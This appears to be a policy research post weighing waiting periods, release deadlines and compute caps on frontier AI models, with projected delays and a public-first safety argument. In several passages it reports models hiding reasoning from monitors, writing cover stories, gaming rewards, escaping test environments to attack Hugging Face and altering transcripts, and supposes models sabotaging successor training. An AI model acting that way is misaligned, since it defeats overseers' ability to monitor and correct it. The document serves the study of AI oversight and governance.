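The case against wide access is that it also arms attackers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that they stand to gain if such models face more scrutiny. Their warning applies only partly to a limit on the gap, because a company could comply by selling access through its own computers, without publishing any weights. It could then watch for abuse, ban users and improve its filters, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model. But filters can fail, and Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models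 are too unsafe* (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources see the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. If they are right, both sides of Sacks's sentence could be true of the same model. Giving several independent institutions access, without a general release, would then be better than either extreme.

### Advantages that would remain

Computing power is the largest advantage that a release rule leaves untouched. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. In a leaked letter, the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic devotes over 70% of its computing power to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less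 than a tenth in the first half of the year. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dwarkesh Patel cites the letter.

A rival with full access to Claude would still have to buy time on chips that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic would decide how much to sell. Forethought recognises this problem and recommends that no small group have much greater AI research ability than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. A limit on the gap covers only the models. In the last row of the table, the leader has more chips, and its lead grows from 5 points to 29 in two years even though everyone has the same model.

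The leader would also keep its training methods secret. Customers can see what a model does and copy some of its abilities by distillation, but they do not learn how the company filtered its data or which of its experiments failed. Those secrets let the company build its next model sooner.

Public access would also do little about the abilities most useful for seizing power. A company that releases a filtered model usually keeps a version without safeguards, and Forethought notes that employees already use such versions. The company would still have exclusive access to hacking and weapons design abilities after a release, and the public would probably not want those abilities released. Protection has to come from supervising the people who use the unfiltered version. Forethought suggests that companies log and review such use and require approval from several people for the riskiest work.

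Limiting the gap between each company's own models also doesn't limit the gap between companies. Suppose the leader's public model scores 200 and its internal one 203, while the second company's best model scores 170. The leader complies with a 5-point margin although it is 33 points ahead. The limit still makes its lead less exclusive, because anyone can pay to use the model that scores 200, including auditors who want to use it to examine the internal model. But the second company only rents that ability and could lose it if the leader raised the price or closed the account. A law meant to make rivals less dependent on the leader would have to guarantee their access, as internal model transparency does, or restrain the leader's own research, as Howard suggests.

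How much a limit would help depends on the market. Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures in *Who Wins AI?* and considers it unsettled which will happen. If training becomes cheap and many companies reach the frontier, competition will prevent an exclusive lead without any limit. If each generation needs more chips, data and capital than the last, a few large companies will dominate even if they release every model immediately. A limit would help most between these extremes, when several companies can afford to compete and private use of a better model would put one of them ahead. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were three points apart in late 2026, which suggests that the two companies were still in that position, though comparing public models cannot show how far apart the private ones were.

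## How much a limit would slow AI-assisted research

Amodei wants a waiting period to slow AI research. A 60-day wait would delay research by less than 60 days per model, because researchers would keep working with the previous model and lose only the new model's advantage over it.

### What one wait costs

Suppose the next model would take researchers R months to build without AI, and that a model with speed s lets them work s times as fast. If they can use the newest model from the first day, they need R/s_new months. If they have to wait W months for it, they first get through W × s_old months' worth of work with the old model, then finish the rest with the new one. The difference between the two schedules is

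extra time per model = W × (1 − s_old / s_new)

If the new model is no better than the old one, the wait doesn't delay research at all. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the wait delays it by half of W. The delay cannot exceed W, however good the new model is. The formula holds as long as researchers don't finish the next model before the wait is over.

In an invented example, each model takes 12 months of unaided work, and researchers work at 1, 2 and 4 times the unaided speed in three successive stages. Without a wait, the stages take 12 + 6 + 3 = 21 months. With a two-month wait, researchers spend the first two months of the second stage at the old speed and complete two months' worth of unaided work. They do the remaining ten months' worth in five months at double speed, so the stage lasts seven months. In the third stage, they complete four months' worth during the wait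 and the remaining eight in two months. The total is 12 + 7 + 4 = 23 months, so four months of waiting delay the company by two months.

These losses add up from model to model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. The table continues the example for three more stages, with the speed doubling each time. It also includes a nine-month wait, like the one the AI Futures Project suggested, and a cap on computing power that halves the speed of research throughout.

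| Stage | Speed with the newest model | Months with no limit | With a 2-month wait | With a 9-month wait | With a cap that halves speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 23.6 | 28 | 38.25 | 47.25 |

The two-month wait makes the second stage a sixth longer and the fourth stage two-thirds longer. In the fifth stage, researchers finish the next model after six weeks, before they can use the last one, so they begin the sixth stage two models behind. With a nine-month wait, they are two models behind by the start of the fourth stage.

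A waiting period therefore slows research little when models improve slowly and a lot when they improve fast. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because it considers a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, the most dangerous case. It adds that people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid may accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow very little. They would still have to accept the inspections.

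The example leaves out at least two things that would make a wait less effective. Good ideas may get harder to find, so each new model may take more work than the last and speed may rise more gradually. A company could also run routine experiments during the wait and save the work that needs the better model until afterward.

### The AI Futures Model

Published projections of the delay come from the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project maintains. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. If a company doubles its software efficiency, it gets as much out of one chip as it used to get out of two.

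In the model, research makes the software more efficient. The pace of research depends on the computing power available for experiments, the amount of work humans and AI models do, and their skill at choosing experiments, or "research taste". Each improvement is harder to find than the one before. An increase in effective compute produces better AI models, which speed up research further by writing code faster and choosing experiments better. The supply of chips grows along a fixed path, by about 180% a year.

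The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to automate coding completely. The estimate used to come from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but it was unclear what length would amount to full automation, or whether any would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to start from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract one from this speed-up, so that no help counts as zero. They then estimate how quickly the result doubles and extend the trend until it reaches the level of full automation.

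In the model of research progress, a waiting period restricts the AI's share of the work. Human researchers keep working and the number of chips keeps growing, but the AI helping them is always a few weeks or months old. The delay depends mainly on how much faster research would go with the newest AI than with one that has completed its wait. That difference is small at first and grows as AI does more of the research.

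### The projected delays

Gould and Bostock used the latest version of the model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

Lifland, who helped build the model, looked at two earlier milestones. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and they assume the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every update. The delays would be shorter if the rule covered only large improvements.

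| Measure | Milestone | Projected delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
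| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| One pretraining run postponed by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

The two sets of estimates for waiting periods are consistent with each other. The delay grows from one milestone to the next, as expected if each new AI model has its own waiting period. But both sets come from the same model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic. If that model is wrong, both sets are wrong in the same way.

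In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, while each day of a 60-day wait delays it by 2.1. The invented example has the same pattern, with each day of a 14-day wait adding 2.5 days of delay and each day of a two-month wait adding 2.2. Near the end of the example, models arrive less than two months apart, so researchers finish the next model before they have felt the full effect of a two-month wait. Something similar probably happens in the AI Futures Model.

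Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Gould and Bostock point out that his own proposal would add much less time than that. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably more, since the delay gained per day shrinks as the wait gets longer. The initial wait under his proposal is only 60 to 90 days, though an agency could extend it that far.

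Postponing a training run causes even less delay. Lifland's median estimate is that a six-week postponement, like Anthropic's, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company continues its research in the meantime, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

### How far the projections depend on their assumptions

A single assumption about research taste can change the forecast by more than any of these waits would. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) uses a variant of the AI Futures Model that separates two kinds of judgement. The first is judging whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale. A company can check this by running the large experiment, so an AI model can improve at it with practice. The second is judging whether a higher score means that the model is more useful or only better at the test.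 This is hard to measure, so ronbodkin expects AI to learn it slowly.

In the original model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both kinds of judgement improve that fast in ronbodkin's variant, AI can outdo top experts in nearly every field by June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027. If the harder kind improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is much larger than the three and a half to five months that Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait. If the slower forecast is right, a waiting period would also be less effective, because new models would speed up research less.

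The projections also depend on how much of the recent acceleration is due to AI. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their additional ideas, and some of the acceleration then comes from the added computing power.

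For one version of this calculation, Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI models. If a new model doubles labour and the number of chips stays the same, research goes 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast. By the formula for a single wait, 60 days without that model would delay research by 19 days instead of 30. A company under a waiting period could also recover some of the lost time by buying more chips.

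### Waiting periods compared with limits on computing power

A more direct way to slow research is to cap the share of computing power that goes into it, as Dean and Larsen propose. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

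In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% would remove about three-quarters of it. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then continue at about 52% of its former speed, which is roughly the cap in the table of stages. The slowdown could be larger, because the AI models that do research also need chips, so a cap would also reduce the labour they supply.

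In the table, the cap adds most of its time at the start. It makes the first stage a year longer but adds less than a month to each of the last two. The nine-month wait adds no time to the first stage, because there is no new model to wait for, but it is stricter than the cap from the fourth stage on. The AI Futures Project likewise expects progress to be faster at low levels of capability and slower at high ones under its nine-month rule than under minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research.

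The group thinks time gained later in AI development is worth more, because by then going too fast is more dangerous and the available AI models are good enough to help with alignment and governance. This favors a waiting period, though the group notes that the slowdown from even a fixed-length wait would not coincide exactly with the period of highest risk. It thinks a well-run system of risk assessments would do better, since a company would have to slow down whenever its models became more dangerous.

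The case for limiting computing power is strongest if AI contributes little to research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better methods come only from computing power spent on experiments. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If the growth of computing power halves, the growth in task length halves too. A waiting period would have no effect in such a model, because the model does not include the AI assistance that the waiting period would take away. By late 2026 this no longer described the leading companies well, as even Tadepalli's lower figure gives AI a substantial share of the acceleration. But a cap on computing power is still the safer choice for someone unsure how much AI matters to research, because it would slow research either way.

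elifland and romeo rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, so that the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period slows it later. If one were much easier to enact, they would push for that one. The difference in projected delays, a year for the cap against a few months for the waiting period, should therefore not count heavily against waiting periods, since it comes largely from comparing a severe cap with a mild wait. In the table, a nine-month waiting period causes a delay of almost 15 months.

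An absolute ceiling on the models that may do AI research, which elifland and romeo call a freeze, works differently from both. Suppose the law in the example bars any model with a speed above 4 from AI research. The first three stages take as long as they would with no limit. Every later stage takes three months, however good the company's newest model is. AI still speeds up research, but the speedup stops growing, so the delay gets longer for as long as the ceiling stays in place.

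### Limits that a company can meet by releasing faster

A waiting period slows research because a company cannot shorten the wait. Under a release deadline, the company's researchers may use a new model from the first day, so W is zero. If the company meets every deadline, the rule slows its research only by taking up staff and chips for the releases.

A limit on the capability gap makes researchers wait only when the public model falls too far behind, so a company that prepares its releases fast enough loses no time. Under Brinton's rule, researchers wait exactly as long as the company takes to prepare the release. Faster preparation shortens the wait, and a company that releases a model on the day it finishes training has none. Patel's version would still impose a 90-day wait in that case, so it is the only rule that depends on release and guarantees a slowdown.

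Faster releases could speed up the whole field. The leader would lose no time, and its competitors' researchers would get a better model sooner, provided the leader let them use it for AI research. People who support a limit to prevent an exclusive lead may accept that, but those who want to gain time for safety research need a rule with a fixed wait, a ceiling or a cap on computing power.

### Fourteen days as practice

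Anthropic's 14-day wait is the only one of these limits that a company has adopted. Häggström calls it hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and all progress halts during each wait, the company would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks the actual number of generations may be far lower. He says Amodei ought to stop, and compares him to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

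Lifland's figure of 84 days is deliberately generous to Anthropic, since research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is 37 days. Lifland still calls the effect "non-negligible", and thinks practising the method would also be useful. In August, the AI Futures Project had made the same case for trial runs. Its members disagreed about whether companies should already be slowing down aggressively, but all of them wanted a moderate trial to begin immediately, so that companies and government would know how to slow down when it mattered more.

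Gaining practice is a good reason for a short wait if the company treats the wait as a trial. To keep its promise, Anthropic has to decide when a model has finished training, which versions count as an advance, and which research is off limits. A wait of 60 days or nine months would raise the same questions, and Anthropic could publish its answers for legislators to use. A two-week wait will not show whether a company would keep to a much longer one while a competitor caught up. The argument from practice also does not answer Häggström, who sees no value in a better method of going slowly.

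## Whether a model too dangerous to release is too dangerous to build its successor

Public-first rules have a safety argument behind them that does not depend on how much they slow research. Patel and Brinton both hold that a company that does not trust a model with the public should not trust it to build the next model. Patel gives the reasoning, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than releasing it.
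2. The problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before using the model in this way.
3. Therefore, a model that is unfit for the public is unfit for AI research.

Patel compares a company that ignores this to someone who thinks their pit bull is too dangerous for the park and so leaves it at home with the baby.

He defends the first premise by pointing out that the successor will be able to do everything the current model can, and more. A group of AI agents in a datacentre might poison the training data for later models, or leave security holes in the sealed-off systems ("sandboxes") where companies test models. The next model would then be more capable, no more trustworthy, and harder to contain.

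That would make building a successor the riskier use overall, but it wouldn't by itself show that a model too dangerous to release is too dangerous to build its successor. Virologists study pathogens that nobody would hand out to the public, and they do so in sealed laboratories, which remove most of the danger of handing them out. Their research can still be very dangerous in other ways. The second premise is enough on its own. If every problem that blocks a release also blocks research use, a model that isn't ready for release isn't ready for research, whichever use is riskier.

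AdamYedidia, who says Patel's essay substantially changed his mind, offers a weaker version of the argument, that a company should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. This version doesn't need the subset premise, but the order only matters if the company learns something about the larger risk by taking the smaller one.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

A company may withhold a model because it would help an attacker, or because the model itself is unreliable. Amodei separates these dangers in his November essay. The risk of misuse depends on the model's safeguards and how the company tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the company trains the model, how well anyone can examine its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong.

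| Unsolved problem | Does it block release? | Does it block building a successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Determined users get past the filters and obtain help with a weapon | Yes | Hardly, if only vetted staff use the model |
| The model cheats on hard tasks and hides it | Yes | Yes, even more so |
| Monitors cannot tell what the model is doing | Yes | Yes, even more so |
| The model would sabotage AI research if it had the chance | Hardly, if customers cannot use it to train its successor | Yes |

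The first row contradicts the subset premise. Suppose a filter against biological weapons fails once in every 100,000 determined attempts. If members of the public make a million attempts, about ten will succeed, and one might be enough for a catastrophe. If a company's staff make five attempts, the chance that any succeeds is 1 in 20,000. So the filter is far too weak for a public release but probably adequate inside the company.

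Anthropic's Mythos models are close to a real example. The company held them back because of their hacking ability until it trusted its new guardrails (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. Much of the protection came from classifiers, which make it harder for a customer to get help with a cyberattack. They do not make the model a more honest researcher, so a model that was unfit for AI research before Anthropic finished them would still be unfit afterward.

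Patel argues, for example, that if a company's monitors cannot catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, nobody should rely on them to catch a rogue group of agents in the datacentre. But a company could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, because they pose different problems. A biology filter looks for a recognisable subject, but a person can try thousands of phrasings to get past it. A sabotage monitor has to find a few harmful lines in a mass of ordinary code, written by a model that may know a great deal about how the monitor works. Patel's inference is much stronger when both monitors depend on the same evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, because a model that has learned to hide its reasoning can evade both.

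The risks from dangerous knowledge and from unreliability are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A model that can break into almost any computer poses limited risk when only vetted staff use it, as long as it does what they ask. If it stops following their instructions, it can use the same skill to escape its sandbox. A company that wants to use such a model for research therefore needs good evidence that the model is reliable, and more capable models require better evidence.

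### What the companies' own staff report

The employees who told Axios that their companies' strongest models may be unreleasable were worried about control as well as misuse. According to Mills, they said that rapid advances had made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Training models with rewards has made them better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by getting around safety guardrails. The most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

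Patel's argument applies fully to a model withheld because it is too dangerous to release. Yet people at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some want the companies to keep the best AI to themselves and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. If nobody can control the model, it could still do harm inside the company, where it may help build its successor.

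The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no test results, so it is hard to tell how serious the failures were. It also doesn't say whether the companies are withholding each model because of what users might do with it or because of what the model itself might do. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself. So Anthropic accepts that internal use is dangerous, but this reply doesn't commit it to keeping a model that is too dangerous to release out of AI research. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Requirements that slow releases but not internal use would widen the gap between internal and public models.

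A law could bar only unreliable models from AI research and still allow those withheld for fear of misuse. But a regulator would then have to find out why a company was withholding a model, and the company would have a strong incentive to blame hostile users. Claude Mythos Preview could have gone into either category, because its hacking ability could be misused and it behaved recklessly in internal use. A public-first rule avoids this dispute by barring every unreleased model, including some that would be safe to use.

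### Danger before release

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, made a related case in January 2025, when models were much weaker. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three dangers: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue its own goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. METR criticised safety policies that focus on testing before release. That approach suits cars and toys, whose main risk is to the buyer, but an AI model can harm the public while still inside the company.

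METR's evidence supports Patel's view that keeping a model unreleased does not make it safe, but METR recommends different remedies. It wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use better, and disclose how they manage the risks. A public-first rule would again treat release as the decisive event, which is the emphasis METR criticised. It would also fail to address some of the dangers METR describes. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, whether or not researchers are using it, and an employee outside the research department could misuse it on the first day.

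The claim that vetted staff can safely use a model too dangerous for the public assumes that somebody is supervising the model. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that models inside the companies have often had little safety testing and run without internal safeguards. He thinks this may have contributed to recent incidents, though he names no specific case.

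The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the internal test from which its models escaped in July 2026 to attack Hugging Face. Gioino adds that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during its tests while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. Testers have good reason to switch off refusals and filters when measuring a model's full hacking ability, so these cases don't show how well the companies protect ordinary research use. But testers can switch off refusals without switching off monitoring, and less monitoring makes an escape harder to notice.

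At first OpenAI treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Nobody had asked the models to attack anyone, so better filters against hostile users would not have addressed the cause.

An internal-only model led the attack, which supports Patel's fears about unreleased models. But Fortune (2026) reported that the other model involved was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had judged Sol fit for public release, yet Sol still took part in the attack when run without its usual safeguards.

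This doesn't refute Patel, who treats fitness for release as necessary but not sufficient for research use. But Brinton's rule would let a company use any released model for research, so on its own it would not have stopped OpenAI from using Sol to build its successor. The rule would also need a separate check on internal use, such as the risk assessments and audits in Amodei's principles for legislation.

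A public-first rule also might not improve a company's internal safeguards, because the company could build excellent filters and monitors for its customers and still let its researchers use the same model without them. A legislator who accepts Patel's reasoning should also require the company to monitor its own use of the model at least as closely as its customers' use.

### Public use as a test

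Patel expects 90 days of public use to help companies correct misaligned behaviour. Millions of customers will try things a company's testers never thought of, and outsiders have less reason than employees to overlook a fault.

Outsiders have found faults in models after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users noticed that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas. None of the tests OpenAI had relied on for the launch specifically measured flattery. The fault was in the model's own behaviour, and ordinary conversations were enough to expose it.

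Claude Fable 5 had a different fault, in its safeguards. Amazon researchers bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the export controls of June 2026. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The gap in the filters was real, though minor by Anthropic's account, and had no bearing on whether Fable 5 would sabotage AI research.

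The filters also limit what outsiders can learn about the underlying model. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On the ProgramBench benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over in every case. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could have seen how Fable 5 handled those tasks, however long it stayed on the market.

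Sabotage would be much harder to find this way than flattery, because customers rarely give a model anything worth sabotaging. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for drawing conclusions from a clean record. If a model has n independent opportunities to misbehave, and observers would notice a share d of any misbehaviour but see none, then with 95% confidence

rate of misbehaviour < 3 / (n × d)

Suppose customers send a billion requests in 90 days, and one in a million resembles work on a new AI model. That gives 1,000 relevant requests. If observers would notice every act of sabotage and report none, the rate of sabotage on such requests is below 0.3%. Researchers who then gave the model a million similar tasks could still face up to 3,000 acts of sabotage. If observers would notice only one act in a hundred, the public trial can show only that the rate is below 30%.

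Even this is optimistic, because n falls almost to zero if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, as Patel would allow. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in similar tasks, but a model that sabotages only its successor's training would have a perfect record with customers. AdamYedidia, who otherwise finds the essay very convincing, also doubts that a trouble-free public period would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor.

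The period before the Hugging Face attack suggests how slow detection can be. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. This happened on OpenAI's own systems, where it had far better records than any customer would. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, says the agents also tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". A model that hid its sabotage with some care could easily go undetected for sixty or ninety days.

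Public use is a better test for frequent, careless cheating. Customers also set hard tasks, and a programmer who pays for working code will notice if the model has faked a test result. If a model often cheats customers this way, researchers should expect it to cheat them too. Ninety days should be long enough to find out, provided the filters let customers give the model difficult programming work.

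During the wait that annawang proposes, testers could give a model staged AI research with chances to sabotage it, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only until the test ends. Customers give the model real tasks, but few of these resemble work on a successor. Closely monitored internal research would test the model on real tasks that do resemble that work, and monitored internal use revealed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

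A law could therefore let a company use the model on a few small research projects, with people checking every result, before the model may work on anything that will train its successor. This would follow AdamYedidia's principle of taking the smaller risk first, and it would also work for a model withheld only because of the dangerous knowledge it contains. The approach would depend heavily on the company's own monitoring, so outside evaluators would have to test that monitoring first, for instance by planting sabotage and seeing whether anyone finds it.

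## What a limit would cost

A company can comply with a limit by releasing its models sooner or by delaying its own use of them. Releasing sooner gives attackers and foreign competitors earlier access to a strong model, while delaying internal use slows the company's research and any protective work it does with the model. Most of the proposed rules leave the choice to the company, which will tend to pick the option that is best for itself, even if the other would be better for everyone else.

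### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a company delaying a release. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison, who is outside the company, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Delaney and Acharya had suggested something similar in AI Frontiers in August 2025, calling the time between internal use and public release an "adaptation buffer" in which security firms could use the newest models to fix flaws first.

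Fixing a software flaw takes much longer than finding it. Somebody has to confirm the flaw and report it to the software's maintainers, who write a patch that users then have to install. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details confidential for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows its progress on the serious flaws in those projects.

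| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts have checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| They confirm that it is serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers have a report | 530 |
| Maintainers have patched it | 75 |

The reports include some flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because most reports were recent and partly because Anthropic may have missed some patches. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. So the delay helped find a great many flaws but, in open-source software, led to far fewer repairs. These are Anthropic's own figures, and no one has published an estimate of how many attacks the delay prevented.

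The delay was also meant to give Anthropic time to build safeguards. On 22 May the company wrote that neither it nor anyone else had strong enough safeguards. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations and said again that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. It released Claude Fable 5 one week later. The filters must have been nearly ready on 2 June, but the quick change shows how much the timing of a release depends on a company's judgement of what is good enough. A legal deadline would have given Anthropic a reason to reach that judgement earlier.

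If the law had required release within a month of first internal use, the deadline would have been 24 March, two weeks before even the defenders got access and eleven weeks before the filters were ready. A three-month deadline would have fallen two days after Anthropic counted those 75 patches. If Anthropic had instead withdrawn the model from its staff, that would have stopped the company's scan of open-source software as well as its AI research.

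A rule that covers only AI research, such as Brinton's, would have been much less disruptive. Anthropic could have run Project Glasswing as it did, and only its AI researchers would have had to wait until June. The danger of premature release therefore comes mostly from release deadlines and limits on the capability gap, which can force a company to choose between releasing a model and giving it up.

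A law could soften a deadline by staging access. For instance, it could let a company serve only vetted defenders for the first 90 days and require general release after that. Everyone else would go without the model in the meantime. Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need such tools. The company would also choose who gets protection first, unless the law set the criteria. If the company's own researchers could use the model during those 90 days, it would have the exclusive advantage that the limit is supposed to prevent, so the first stage should allow security work but not AI research.

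A long first stage would bring diminishing returns. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Once that happens, withholding one company's model no longer keeps the ability away from attackers.

### Filters built to a deadline

A company can also release early with strong filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But a strict filter is quicker to build than a precise one. At its launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users complained the safeguards were too broad. A shorter deadline would probably have led to even broader filters, which would have hindered biologists and security staff doing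 legitimate work.

A company also cannot count on its filters to hold. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. It therefore also tries to catch attackers quickly, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. The company says this policy causes real problems with customers. A business that has promised its own clients not to store their data may be unable to use the model.

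A hurried release also raises the risk of a recall. The export controls of June 2026 kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. There is no published figure for the lost sales, but at Anthropic's August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, a model that raised sales by 5% would bring in about $270 million a month.

### Models for competitors to copy

Distillation needs only a model's answers, so it becomes possible as soon as a company sells access. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data from Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a larger campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

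| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic made the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used more than 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

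The MiniMax campaign is the most direct evidence of what faster release would do. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. If Anthropic had released the model a month earlier, MiniMax could have started copying it that much sooner.

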